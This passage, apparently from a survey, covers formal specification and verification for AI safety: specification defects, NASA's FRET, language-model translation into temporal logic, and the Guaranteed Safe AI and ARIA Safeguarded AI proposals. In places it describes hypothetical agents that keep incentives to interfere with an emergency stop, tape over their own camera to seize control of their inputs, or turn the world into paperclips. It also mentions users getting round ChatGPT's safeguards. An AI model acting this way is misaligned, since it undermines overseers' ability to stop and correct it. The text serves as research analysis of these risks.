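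The agent is now indifferent to the terminal's signal, meaning that no change to the signal would affect the total reward in the planning world. But it is not indifferent to the terminal itself, which contains metal it could turn into paperclips. This omission is easier to notice because the formal property is precise about the signal. Holtman suggests placing the terminal far from the factory and giving the agent a more accessible source of scrap.

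### Specifications that nobody can run

Holtman's definitions specify what an agent should compute, but not how to compute it. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, make a broader case for starting with a specification in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They argue that for AI systems more intelligent than people, developers need a formal understanding of why the system should work, in addition to extensive testing and an intuition that it will go on working.

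In one experiment, an evolutionary algorithm had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. Instead, it produced a circuit that used the tracks on its board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. The algorithm would not have found this solution on a simulated board that had only the features the simulation's designers considered relevant. This illustrates the limits of testing, because a search process in the real world can use anything that is there, including things nobody thought to put in the test.

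By a formal understanding, Soares and Fallenstein mean knowing exactly what problem the system should solve, and why this particular system can be expected to solve it. The explanation of why has to wait until the system exists, but researchers can work on the statement of the problem in advance. Their model for this is computer chess. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because a machine's steps follow necessarily from one another and a chess player's moves do not. In 1950, Claude Shannon described an ideal procedure that answers the objection. It considers every possible continuation and works backwards from the ends of the games. If a win for White is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss $-1$, the value of a position $x$ is

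$$V(x)=\begin{cases}\text{the result} & \text{if the game is over}\\ \max_a V(f(x,a)) & \text{if White is to move}\\ \min_a V(f(x,a)) & \text{if Black is to move}\end{cases}$$

where $f(x,a)$ is the position after move $a$. Nobody can run this procedure from the opening position. With 30 legal moves in each position and 40 moves by each player, there would be about $10^{118}$ games to consider. But it defines what a good move is, and so explains what a practical chess program is trying to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein say that it would be hard to justify confidence in a chess heuristic without this understanding.

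The procedure doesn't specify how to judge a position when the search has to stop early, which is most of the work in writing a practical program, or how to divide the time on the clock. If every move loses against perfect play, it rates them all the same, although some would be much harder for a human opponent to exploit. It also describes only the board, so it doesn't cover a robot player that wins by knocking the pieces over.

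Marcus Hutter's AIXI, from 2000, is a similar idealisation for an agent in an unknown environment. At each step, the agent receives an input and produces an output, and its reward depends on the inputs. AIXI considers every computer program $q$ that could be generating those inputs and gives more weight to shorter ones. In outline, it follows the policy

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \sum_q 2^{-\ell(q)}\,V_q(\pi)$$

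where $\ell(q)$ is the length of the program in bits and $V_q(\pi)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ would earn if $q$ were the environment. A program that is 10 bits shorter than another starts with 1,024 times the weight. As inputs arrive, AIXI drops the programs that would have produced different ones. No computer can do this exactly, because there are infinitely many programs and no general method for telling which of them will ever produce another output.

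Of the planner's four parts, AIXI specifies how to estimate, predict and search, but leaves the reward to the designer. It also requires the reward to depend on what the agent observes. Soares and Fallenstein object that an agent that did very well by this standard would probably take control of its own inputs. If a powerful version of the corridor robot earned points whenever its camera showed an empty shared cell, it could put tape over the camera. The requirement $R$ doesn't have this flaw, because it refers to whether a person is in the cell, not to what the camera shows. But to score a plan by $R$, the planner has to find people in its model of the world. When that model is an arbitrary computer program, nobody knows in general how to tell which part of it represents a person, or even a diamond, to use Soares and Fallenstein's example.

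AIXI is also separate from its environment and interacts with it only through inputs and outputs. A real agent runs on a computer that is part of the world, so its actions can damage or change that computer. Soares and Fallenstein regard a specification for such agents as an open problem. So AIXI is further from a usable standard than Shannon's procedure. A program that made the moves Shannon's procedure recommends would play chess perfectly, but one that made the choices AIXI recommends could still be very dangerous, depending on the reward.

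Soares and Fallenstein concede that practice often comes before theory, and argue only that certain theoretical insights should come first where mistakes can kill people. This is a claim about what would be safe, and developers may not wait. A later essay, *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, no longer treats finishing the alignment work before the capabilities arrive as a feasible plan, unless theorists achieve an uncharacteristically impressive breakthrough. The argument for understanding a system before building it may still be right, but it would then be a reason to build more slowly rather than a prediction that the theory will be ready.

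### Whether the effort pays

In late 2021, Holtman and Adam Shimi, two alignment researchers who knew formal methods well, disagreed about whether those methods could help make AGI safe.

Holtman had in mind a style of work promoted by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, in which the programmer starts with a specification and writes the program and its proof together, rather than proving millions of lines of finished code correct. The next line of the proof often shows what the next line of code has to be. Holtman thought this was particularly useful for programs that run on several computers at once, where trial and error works badly. He valued the mathematics mainly because it shows a designer what a program is doing more clearly than the code does. For example, a loop invariant can explain a loop better than the loop's code can.

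Shimi replied that this approach still needs a specification, and that useful safety properties for an AGI are extremely hard to state. He also questioned the evidence from distributed programs, because even the most advanced distributed algorithms are very difficult to prove correct, though they are shorter and simpler than an early student project. He saw little reason to expect that a method that is so hard to apply to small programs would work for the most complex program ever written.

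Holtman answered that researchers should state limited safety properties and design mechanisms that have them, instead of trying to specify all human goals and values at once. He also disputed that AI programs are especially complex, arguing that a few lines of pseudocode can describe most learning algorithms. Those lines do describe the algorithm, but much of what a trained system does depends on what it has learned, which they don't reveal. Holtman's own designs deal with this by assuming that the learned function is accurate enough, which leaves the hard part, justifying that assumption, to someone else.

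They also disagreed about whether the proofs were worth the money and time. Shimi said that companies pay for formal proofs only when they have to, usually because lives are at stake, and even then rarely consider the money well spent, because the product seldom gets noticeably better. Many AGI developers don't believe in the danger, and a developer who accepted a two-year delay might lose the race to a less careful one. Holtman thought two person-years was a small effort given how many people an AGI could kill. He expected researchers, rather than developers, to do the work by designing and publishing the safety mechanisms in advance. Developers could then add them to their systems much more quickly.

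Holtman's reply on delay is good if the mechanisms work with any learning system, as he intends. The labour may also matter less now that AI systems can write many of the proofs. Neither point resolves Shimi's doubt about whether the properties are worth proving. The emergency stop gives some support to both Holtman and Shimi. Holtman stated a limited property precisely, which made it possible to distinguish a deliberate omission from a modelling error and to list the incentives that remain. But people want the agent to let them use the stop button, and the property he achieved is only that the agent has no direct reason to prevent them.

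## Mistakes in the specification itself

Holtman knew that his emergency-stop property was weaker than what people want from a stop button. Engineers often don't know when their own formulas are weaker than what they want. The case for a formal specification depends on people being able to write at least some important requirements correctly. Some of the mistakes they make are much harder to find than others.

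### Four defects

Suppose the corridor robot's building has a lab. The mail room wants every order from the lab to lead to a delivery there, the security office wants the robot to stay out, and the lab will certainly place an order at some point. If $o$ means that the lab places an order, the three conditions together are:

$$\Box(o\to\Diamond\,(p=\mathrm{lab}))\ \wedge\ \Box(p\neq\mathrm{lab})\ \wedge\ \Diamond o$$

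The three parts contradict each other, because no run satisfies all of them. An engineer who compares the parts two at a time won't notice, since every pair is consistent. For instance, the robot can obey both the mail room and the security office as long as nobody orders anything. A program can detect the contradiction by searching for a run that satisfies the whole formula and finding none. Some programs also print a small group of parts that conflict.

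A requirement can be consistent and still be impossible for any controller to meet. An engineer who wants to protect people might write $\Box(h=0)$, which requires the shared cell never to contain a person. Some runs satisfy this, but people decide where they walk, so no software in the robot can guarantee it. To detect the problem, a program must be told which variables the robot controls, so that it can check whether the robot has a strategy that meets the requirement whatever its environment does.

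A robot can also satisfy a rule only because the rule's condition never arises. Let $s$ mean that the camera shows someone in the shared cell, and $w$ that the robot sounds a warning. The following rule requires a warning whenever the robot sees someone in that cell from the bypass:

$$\Box\big((p\in\{d_1,\dots,d_6\}\wedge s)\to\Diamond w\big)$$

The camera cannot see the shared cell from the bypass, so a robot with no loudspeaker satisfies the rule. A model checker therefore reports a pass. A vacuity checker can replace $\Diamond w$, the requirement that the robot eventually give a warning, with an impossible condition and repeat the check. If the robot still passes, the warning requirement did not affect the result.

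The remaining defect is a formula that is consistent, achievable and relevant but has the wrong meaning. Suppose the building's rule is that the robot may enter the shared cell except when someone is in it, and let $g$ mean that the software permits entry. An engineer writes $\Box(h=0\to g)$. This constrains the software only while the cell is empty, so software that always permits entry satisfies it. To forbid entry to an occupied cell, the engineer needed $\Box(h=1\to\neg g)$. A program can't find this mistake from only the formula and a model of the robot, because somebody could reasonably want either rule. It also needs information about what the people in the building want.

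Grimm, Hartzog and Smart (2017), in *An Education Model of Reasonable and Good-Faith Effort for Autonomous Systems*, give a less obvious example. A security robot patrols a factory, confronts anyone it detects, asks for a security pass and raises an alarm if it can't verify one. Under these rules, the robot would keep detecting and confronting the same person, so the designers would have to add a rule about tracking people it has already met. The terms used in the rules can also be misleading. In this design, a "person" is a person-shaped blob in an infrared image, and a "security pass" is a radio tag within ten feet. A correct formula about people could therefore hold for the blobs but not for the actual people.

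### The specification bottleneck

In *Specification*, expanded from a 2016 talk, Rozier argues that specification is probably the biggest bottleneck in checking autonomous systems. In one study of an automated air traffic control system, people spent over 100 hours preparing the inputs to the model checker, which then ran for less than 10 hours. A follow-up study of many more possible designs took over 1,000 person-hours of preparation and about 135 hours of checking (1,620 checks averaging about 5 minutes each).

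The inputs included models of the system as well as requirements, so these figures don't show how long the requirements alone took. Rozier expects the modelling to become less of a burden because synthesis programs can derive a design from a formula, though people would still have to supply the formula.

According to Rozier, some critical NASA systems never had formal requirements, and some NASA projects define them only when testing begins. A single sentence in written requirements may mix a description of the design, the desired behaviour and legal argument. Programs can extract rules from existing code, but checking the code against those rules only compares it with itself. Such a program might extract from the original corridor robot the rule that a delivery robot should always take the corridor. Rozier cites estimates that engineers introduce 70% of faults during early design but find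 only 3.5% then, and that a fault can cost 300 to 1,000 times as much to remove after the system is finished.

Rozier proposes debugging a specification before using it. For each formula $\varphi$, engineers should check that some run satisfies $\varphi$ and that some run satisfies $\neg\varphi$. If no run satisfies $\varphi$, every design fails, and if no run satisfies $\neg\varphi$, every design passes. Engineers should also check that some run satisfies all the formulas together. Other checks detect conditions that never arise, requirements that no controller can meet, and behaviour that no requirement covers.

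These checks would catch the contradiction about the lab, the rule about keeping people out of the shared cell, and the useless warning, but the faulty entry rule would pass most of them. A coverage check might show that the rule leaves $g$ unconstrained while the cell is occupied, but someone would still have to decide whether that was intentional.

Some rules are easier to write correctly because physics or an instruction manual determines what they should be. Rozier recommends several kinds for monitoring aircraft, including limits on sensor readings and on how fast they can change. If a reading implies that an aircraft is falling faster than gravity allows, the sensor is faulty. A monitor that checks how much charge the corridor robot uses on each move applies a similar rule. Such rules are rarely controversial, but they don't help with the harder job of writing down what people want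 the robot to do.

### "Make paperclips" as a requirement

In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a machine far more intelligent than people is told to make as many paperclips as possible, and it eventually turns the whole world into paperclips. In *Superintelligence Safety*, Kaindl and Ferdigg (2019) regard the command "Make paperclips" as a requirement that isn't specified precisely enough.

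Read as a requirement, the command to make paperclips might mean $\Diamond(n\ge 1)$, where $n$ is the number of paperclips, and a single paperclip would satisfy it. The disaster follows if the machine treats the command as an objective to maximise, and the wording allows either reading. The command also omits the quantity, the deadline, the materials the machine may use and everything it must leave alone. A factory manager who gives employees the same command can rely on them to fill in these details.

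On this view, a machine can do harm without malice if it meets an incomplete requirement and still ruins what people care about. Kaindl and Ferdigg think existing requirements methods can probably handle most proposals for limiting a machine's capabilities, such as confining it to approved channels or shutting it down when a test detects dangerous activity. Engineers would write these limits as constraints on the machine.

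Kaindl and Ferdigg concede that requirements engineering has no general solution to incomplete requirements. Formal logic can remove ambiguity from a sentence, but someone must still connect the symbol for "paperclip" to objects in the world. Limiting the number of paperclips may not be enough either. Bostrom argues that a machine told to make a million paperclips might use unlimited resources to become more certain that it had made them.

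Even if a requirement were complete, a malevolent machine could understand it and ignore it. Kaindl and Ferdigg also expect a superintelligent machine to form new goals while it runs, whereas existing theories of requirements cover only the goals of stakeholders. They call for a new theory that would cover both sets of goals and require them to agree, but they don't supply one.

### Translating a rule with FRET

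Structured-language tools deal with a more modest problem, which is that ordinary English sentences often have several meanings. NASA's FRET, the Formal Requirement Elicitation Tool, has engineers write each requirement as a sentence with fixed fields. A rule that the corridor robot should sound a warning when someone is in view could become:

> whenever person_in_view Robot shall within 2 ticks satisfy warning

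The fields here are the condition, the component, the word "shall", the timing and the response. An optional field at the start can limit the rule to one mode of operation. Writing $v$ for "someone is in view", the sentence corresponds to

$$\Box(v\to\Diamond_{[0,2]}\,w)$$

If the engineer replaces "whenever" with "upon", the rule applies only at the moment when someone comes into view. With $\bigcirc$ for "at the next step", the formula becomes

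$$(v\to\Diamond_{[0,2]}\,w)\ \wedge\ \Box\big((\neg v\wedge\bigcirc v)\to\bigcirc\Diamond_{[0,2]}\,w\big)$$

where the first part covers a person who is already in view at the start. Suppose someone is in view from step 1 to step 4, and the warning sounds only at step 2. This satisfies the "upon" rule. It breaks the "whenever" rule, because someone is in view at step 3 and no warning sounds at steps 3 to 5. The choice would also matter for the security robot. An "upon" rule would have it confront each person once, although somebody who walked behind a shelf and out again would count as a new arrival.

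Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, added the "whenever" condition and a field for probabilities. They had to decide where the probability belongs in the formula. Two possibilities for the warning rule are:

$$P_{>0.99}\big[\Box(v\to\Diamond_{[0,2]}\,w)\big]\qquad\qquad \Box\big(v\to P_{>0.99}[\Diamond_{[0,2]}\,w]\big)$$

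If someone comes into view on only 0.5% of trips, a robot with a broken loudspeaker satisfies the formula on the left, because the other 99.5% need no warning. The formula on the right requires the warning to be reliable whenever it is needed. Mavridou and colleagues chose this arrangement partly to avoid rules that systems satisfy only because the condition is rare. The extended language could express 334 of the 391 requirements they collected from research papers, a public benchmark and an aviation company.

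Even experts in logic made mistakes in the translation. To find them, the team generated more than 7,000 small random models. One program worked out whether each model should satisfy a requirement, and a model checker evaluated the generated formula on the same model. The comparison showed that some rules for a mode had no effect if the mode never ended. A robot stuck in delivery mode could have ignored every delivery-mode rule written that way. The faulty and correct versions differed by one word in an intermediate language, and Mavridou and colleagues say that a manual inspection could easily have missed the error.

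An automatic translator can ensure that each sentence has the meaning FRET gives it, but people still have to check that this is the meaning they want. Checking 21 requirements from the aviation company took about 30 hours of discussion over several months, with a partner who knew formal logic. One of the English requirements calls for detection with a probability "greater than 0.99%", which literally sets the minimum at just under one chance in a hundred. The formal version requires more than 0.9999, and choosing between the two took someone who knew which number was right.

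### Translation by language models

Language models can translate ordinary English into temporal logic in seconds, but they often get the meaning wrong. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) had six models each translate 15 requirements from real software documents five times, for a total of 450 formulas. The share of formulas with the correct meaning ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2, with Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 81% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 75%.

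Only 2 of the 450 formulas had incorrect syntax, but 32 left out part of the requirement, and 23 could be true of a run that violated the requirement. The models did worst on a rule that permits manual override except under two conditions, getting only 5 of 30 formulas right. Like the engineer who wrote the robot's entry rule, they often constrained the permitted cases and left the forbidden ones open. They got 8 of 30 right on a rule that only the person who started a call may talk while everyone else listens, and many of the other formulas covered only one of the two roles. They made no errors on a longer rule with an explicit "until" structure. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

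In Andresel, Mateis and colleagues' *LTLGuard* (2026), small models that an organisation can run on its own computers translated 70 requirements. The tools around the models included a program that blocks ungrammatical output and another that supplies similar examples. These are some of the results, including a test on 36 harder requirements:

| Task and system | Correct syntax | Correct meaning |
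|---|---:|---:|
| 70 requirements, Mistral-7B alone | 10.0% | 7.1% |
| 70 requirements, Mistral-7B with all the tools | 92.8% | 38.5% |
| 70 requirements, Qwen2.5-14B with its best set of tools | 97.1% | 78.6% |
| 36 hard requirements, Qwen2.5-14B, similar examples available | 100.0% | 75.0% |
| 36 hard requirements, Qwen2.5-14B, overlapping examples removed | 97.2% | 50.0% |

The tools made Mistral-7B much more useful, but also made its mistakes harder to spot. It produced well-formed formulas with the wrong meaning about 3% of the time without the tools and about 54% of the time with them. An engineer notices a formula that a program can't read, but may accept a wrong one that the program can read.

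Some of the errors are debatable because the English has more than one reasonable reading. "Whenever a and b do not hold" can mean that both are false or that at least one is. When Andresel and colleagues accepted plausible alternatives, the figure in the last row rose from 50.0% to 63.9%.

The gap between syntax and meaning can be wider for planning problems. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that language models write planning problems in PDDL with correct syntax more than 96% of the time, but with correct meaning only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time on a benchmark called Planetarium. It also notes that such scores require a reference answer, which nobody has for a new domain. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) gives separate scores for syntax, whether any run satisfies the formula, whether the formula is trivial, and whether it matches a reference formula.

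In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o and GPT-5 translated whole plans from English into a formal model and a formula for the plan's goal. A model checker then decided whether each plan was valid. The checker could not process 6.9% of GPT-5's translations. Its verdict was right for 95.9% of the others, or about 89% of all the plans. When GPT-5 judged the plans directly, it was right 99.6% of the time. GPT-4o also did better without the formal step.

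A verdict can be correct even when the translation is wrong. Ramani and colleagues found that some of GPT-5's models passed the check without fully reflecting the plan's intent. They value the formal approach for its guarantees, but those guarantees apply only to the translated plan. The stronger argument for the approach may be that people can inspect and correct a formal model, which they can't do with a judgement given without one.

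### How a proof can mislead

A proof that a system satisfies a formula shows that the system meets the requirement only if the formula expresses the requirement correctly. If software for the corridor robot permits entry at all times, a model checker will correctly prove that it satisfies $\Box(h=0\to g)$. The team may then assume the requirement is met and stop testing the entry software, although a test with someone in the shared cell could have exposed the fault.

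The usual process also tends to miss the worst mistakes, which are formulas so weak that bad designs pass, because a pass gives nobody a reason to recheck the formula. A formula that is too strict is easier to catch, because it makes good designs fail, and an engineer who studies the model checker's counterexample may notice the error. A weak formula is more dangerous if a synthesis program derives the software from it, because software that always permits entry is about the simplest that satisfies the entry rule.

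Small error rates add up across a specification. If each formula has an 83% chance of being right, like those from GPT 5.2, and the errors are independent, a set of ten formulas has about a 16% chance of having no mistakes. Proving that the system satisfies all ten does not make the formulas more likely to be right.

### Examples, second versions and counterexamples

People who can't read temporal logic can usually judge an example. Before anyone translates the entry rule, the people who run the building could say which of four situations they would accept:

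| Shared cell | Software | People's answer | $\Box(h=0\to g)$ | $\Box(h=1\to\neg g)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Permits entry | Acceptable | Passes | Passes |
| Empty | Refuses entry | Undecided | Fails | Passes |
| Occupied | Permits entry | Unacceptable | Passes | Fails |
| Occupied | Refuses entry | Acceptable | Passes | Passes |

The third row shows that the first formula is wrong. The second row shows that the English phrase "may enter" leaves open whether the software can ever refuse entry to an empty cell. Rules about timing need longer examples, but people can judge those the same way. Grimm and colleagues recommend complete scenarios for this purpose, which describe the environment and give a sequence of expected events.

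A program can choose useful examples if it has two candidate formulas. It searches for a trace that satisfies

$$(\varphi_1\wedge\neg\varphi_2)\ \vee\ (\neg\varphi_1\wedge\varphi_2)$$

If a trace satisfies one of two candidate readings of a requirement and violates the other, a person can rule out one reading by judging whether the trace is acceptable. If no such trace exists, the readings are equivalent. Suppose the requirement is that a warning follows every sighting of a person. A trace in which the warning sounds at the same step as the sighting, and never again, satisfies the reading "at once" but violates the reading "at some later step". Andresel and colleagues mention an earlier tool, LLMon, that produces several readings of a requirement and shows users traces of this kind.

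The second candidate can come from another engineer or another model. Agreement between the two candidates is reassuring only if their sources were unlikely to make the same mistake. On the manual-override rule, 25 of the 30 formulas from six models were wrong, often in the same way, so a majority vote would probably have confirmed the error. Comparisons work better when the two versions come from different methods. The FRET team found its fault by checking formulas against a separate program that calculated the expected answers directly.

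Designers can also compare a specification with a separately written design. In *Agent Design Consistency Checking via Planning* (2017), Yadav, Thangarajah and Sardina use a planner to search for a run of an agent's design that follows a required scenario. In their example, the scenario for a bookseller includes checking the stock before taking payment, but the design has no such step. The comparison reveals the mismatch, and a person then decides which document to change.

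When a model checker or a test produces a counterexample, an engineer should ask whether the run is really unacceptable before changing the robot. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of trials that robot-programming agents failed. In about a quarter of these trials, the test applied a success condition that the instruction didn't mention or that contradicted it.

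A pass needs review too, although it comes with no counterexample to read. Engineers can create one by testing the specification on behaviour they know is bad. The original corridor robot, which drives through the shared cell whether or not anyone is there, is a good test. If the robot passes, the specification is too weak. If it fails, the engineers have ruled out one mistake and can try a robot with a different fault.

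## Whether open environments can be specified at all

The corridor robot's specification is short because the building has 12 positions and the only relevant fact about people is whether anyone is in the shared cell. No fixed list covers everything that may turn up on a city street. Some researchers nevertheless want mathematical guarantees for AI systems that act in such places, and the most ambitious proposal is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024).

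They argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence in a system that could do great harm. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Test results can also go out of date. A million safe miles are little evidence that a driverless car will stay safe if human drivers start to behave more aggressively around it.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

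A guaranteed safe AI system, in their sense, comes with a quantitative guarantee that depends on three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier works out how far the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right. This is Zave and Jackson's scheme on a larger scale, with the world model as $K$, the safety specification as $R$ and the system's behaviour in place of $S$.

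Let $S$ now be the set of world states, $A$ the actions and $O$ the observations. Write $\Delta(X)$ for the probability distributions over a set $X$ and $\mathcal P(X)$ for its subsets. The policy $\pi$, world model $m$, specification $\psi$ and verifier $V_\psi$ have these types:

$$\begin{aligned}
\pi&:(O\times A)^*\times O\to\Delta(A) &\qquad m&:S\times A\to\mathcal P(\Delta(O\times S))\\
\psi&:\Pi\times M\to[0,1] &\qquad V_\psi&:\Pi\times M\to\mathcal P([0,1])
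\end{aligned}$$

Here $\Pi$ is the set of all policies and $M$ is the set of all world models. The guarantee holds if $V_\psi(\pi,m)$ lies in a range that people have agreed to permit. For the corridor robot, $\psi$ could be the probability of ever sharing a cell with a person. If the verifier returns the interval from 0 to 0.001 and the permitted range is 0 to 0.01, the robot passes.

The definition also allows a verifier that keeps improving its answer as it runs. As printed, it requires the set of possible values to grow with time, so a verifier that began with the exact answer and ended with "somewhere between 0 and 1" would conform. This is presumably a slip, since the set should shrink as the answer becomes more accurate.

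Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the training data imply the assumptions | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Learned black-box simulator | Judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against models from science | Ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | Standard tests |
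| 3 | Causal models that experts have audited in full | Hand-written rules for limited properties | Randomised tests from templates |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they soundly simplify physics | Logic, with neural networks for some concepts | Automated search for failures from outside |
| 5 | None; the specification covers all possible worlds | AI-written parts that people have audited | The same search, with access to internal states |
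| 6 | | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety | Sampling that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | | Everything people might want in any context | The same, starting where failures seem likeliest |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | | | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

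They consider only verifiers at levels 8 to 10 strong enough. The corridor robot's formula is a level 3 specification, and the short proof that the bypass satisfies it reaches level 10. But a high level in one column doesn't make up for a low one in another. For example, a level 10 proof about the robot's original simulator would still leave out people.

### When the world model may be wrong

The world model returns a set of probability distributions because it has to represent both Bayesian uncertainty, where people can assign probabilities to the possibilities, and Knightian uncertainty, where they can't. The verifier has to consider each possibility that falls under Knightian uncertainty.

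Suppose the engineers know only that someone is in the shared cell on between 1% and 5% of arrivals, and the building's risk limit is 4%. An engineer who gave the two extremes equal weight would calculate a risk of 3% and accept the corridor route. A verifier that treats the range as Knightian uses the worst value, 5%, and rejects the route. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest the second approach for people's behaviour. The world model would list the things each person might do, and the verifier would check that the specification holds for every one.

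Engineers can also learn a distribution over whole models from data. Calculating it exactly is usually intractable, so they would have to approximate it. Averaging over models helps when some of them are right, but not when every candidate leaves out the same thing.

The proposal also weakens the guarantee to account for uncertainty about the model. If the probability of error is at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, the bound is $(1-\epsilon)^n$, essentially the same as in the accuracy clause. Developers can keep $n$ small by approving a system for a limited period and verifying it again before each new period. Fresh observations would correct errors in the estimated state, but risk would still accumulate over many short periods.

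### The planner's model and the verifier's model

A planner needs a simulator that is fast and usually right, but a verifier needs a model that people can audit and that leaves out nothing dangerous, even if it runs slowly and includes events that never happen. Dalrymple and colleagues allow the simulator and the model to be entirely different. They don't require the AI system to be interpretable or built in a particular way, because the verifier has to approve what the system does.

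For instance, the corridor robot could plan with a learned simulator in which people always step aside. In the verifier's world model, people could enter the shared cell at any time. The planner would propose the corridor, and the verifier would reject it. If engineers used one model for both jobs, the verifier could still catch mistakes in the search but not in the model.

The case for a separate model depends partly on the model being simpler than the system it checks. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. This argument works well when an environment has short rules, but nobody has a short set of rules for what pedestrians do. That may be why Dalrymple and colleagues want to model people by listing what they might do instead of predicting what they will do.

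### Proofs about symbols and the physical world

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal, objects that a proof applies to a system of symbols, and that no proof can establish that a physical machine matches those symbols. His main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. NASA's engineers used a formal tool to show that the landing software had no design errors of the kinds it checked. This did not guarantee that the rover would land, or even that a transistor in its computer would work. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions.

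Dickson also argues that the most serious threats are too complex to model and measure. One of the proposal's examples is a machine that makes DNA and refuses sequences that could cause harm. He thinks that predicting precisely what a new virus does to a person would require physically simulating the virus and the whole body over several years. In 2022, an advanced simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. The starting data are another obstacle. A map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, took up 1.4 petabytes.

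The DNA example is weaker than it looks, because a guarantee doesn't always need an exact prediction. Engineers could state and check a rule that a machine makes only sequences from an approved list, without simulating the body. The rule would exclude many useful new sequences, and people would still have to establish that the approved ones are harmless, including in combination. Dalrymple and colleagues call such conditions conservative, meaning that they are sufficient for safety but stricter than necessary.

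Part of the dispute is over the word "guarantee". Dickson says engineering models of bridges and buildings give estimates, whereas the advocates want failure rates of zero. He quotes most often from an earlier paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who both also worked on the 2024 proposal. The 2024 definition counts an upper limit on the probability of harm as a guarantee, and in some cases only an estimate of that limit. Dalrymple and colleagues use bridges as an encouraging precedent. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory helped bring the rate below 0.4%. Under the weaker 2024 definition, the two positions are fairly close, although an estimated limit offers less protection against an adversary who looks for the cases the estimate missed.

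The proposal offers three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that the world model should include its own uncertainty. This avoids overstating the guarantee, but may leave it too weak to be useful. The second is that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. It wouldn't show that people can have models they can audit, since the AI system's model might exist only in its network. An attacker also has to predict the results of only one plan, while the verifier has to cover every plan it approves. The third and strongest reply is that every safety method makes assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them visible.

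Omohundro replied to Dickson that engineers can design new systems to be verifiable, so they don't have to verify arbitrary ones. He added that physicists already know the laws behind everyday events. His point about design is persuasive for locks, chips and sensors. But knowing the laws of physics doesn't supply the measurements Dickson said were missing, as Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote.

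Dickson's remaining objection is that a proof might not describe the machine someone is using. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that proofs will let parties cooperate with little trust in one another. But a user can't see whether a company's server runs the system in the proof, and a manufacturer might have added a back door, so somebody would have to inspect the hardware repeatedly.

### Testing the whole system

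Sifakis and Harel (2023), in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, reach a similar conclusion from systems engineering. They think autonomous systems are too complex for traditional modelling, and that systems built entirely by machine learning are too hard to explain. They recommend combining the two approaches. They consider simulation and testing the only realistic way to validate a whole system.

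Their reason is partly that the whole system includes more than one machine. Cars join and leave traffic, so the number of agents changes, and each agent has its own goals. A driverless car may repeat its cycle of perceiving and deciding every tenth of a second, so a trip can take hundreds of thousands of cycles. By the formula above, a 95% guarantee over 100,000 cycles (2 hours and 47 minutes) requires a world model that is wrong on at most one cycle in about 2 million.

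Sifakis and Harel don't think current testing is good enough either. They want more powerful models and formal criteria for success, which still requires a specification, though not a proof about the whole system. Their position is compatible with the claim that tests can't provide high assurance. If both are right, nobody can yet provide high assurance for a complete autonomous system in an open environment.

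Defenders of guarantees can accept some of this by promising less. They would limit the domain in which the system works, use monitors to detect when an assumption fails, and then hand over to a backup controller. Sifakis and Harel also describe a trend towards assurance at run time. The backup needs weaker assumptions than the main controller, and usually has a smaller job. Let $W$ be the set of states from which the backup can keep people safe, and let $T_w$ give the next states that the weaker assumptions allow. The main controller may take action $a$ in state $x$ only if

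$$T_w(x,a)\subseteq W$$

Suppose the corridor robot's backup drives it back to the start. It can do this from $c_2$ and arrive with 4 units of charge. The backup can't help if someone steps into $c_3$ at the same moment as the robot, so under the original assumptions the robot may never enter that cell. The engineers could add the assumption that anyone who enters the cell was standing beside it, in view of the camera, one step earlier. The robot could then go through when the cell and its surroundings are empty, and otherwise turn back without delivering. The guarantee would fail if someone ran into the cell from farther away.

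### How the Safeguarded AI programme changed

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to test these ideas in a programme that now has £59 million in funding. In the original plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), AI systems would help experts write a world model and a specification, search for proofs, and train a controller that satisfied the specification. A "gatekeeper" would let the controller act only within the proven limits. The programme's goal was to demonstrate this in at least one area, such as balancing a power grid, and to have an organisation use the result in production.

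An argument about international competition motivated the demonstration. Rival developers might agree to use powerful AI only inside gatekeepers if guaranteed systems could make the world safe from rogue AI within 15 years and, in the meantime, earn more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's thesis of May 2026, no longer relies on such an agreement.

| | First thesis (2024) | Thesis of May 2026 |
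|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Show that gatekeepers can make powerful AI safe to deploy | Let AI agents model and verify critical systems at much greater speed and scale |
| Specialised machine learning | One major research effort | Cancelled, with £18 million moved to the toolkit |
| First applications | Physical operations such as power grids and supply chains | Cybersecurity |
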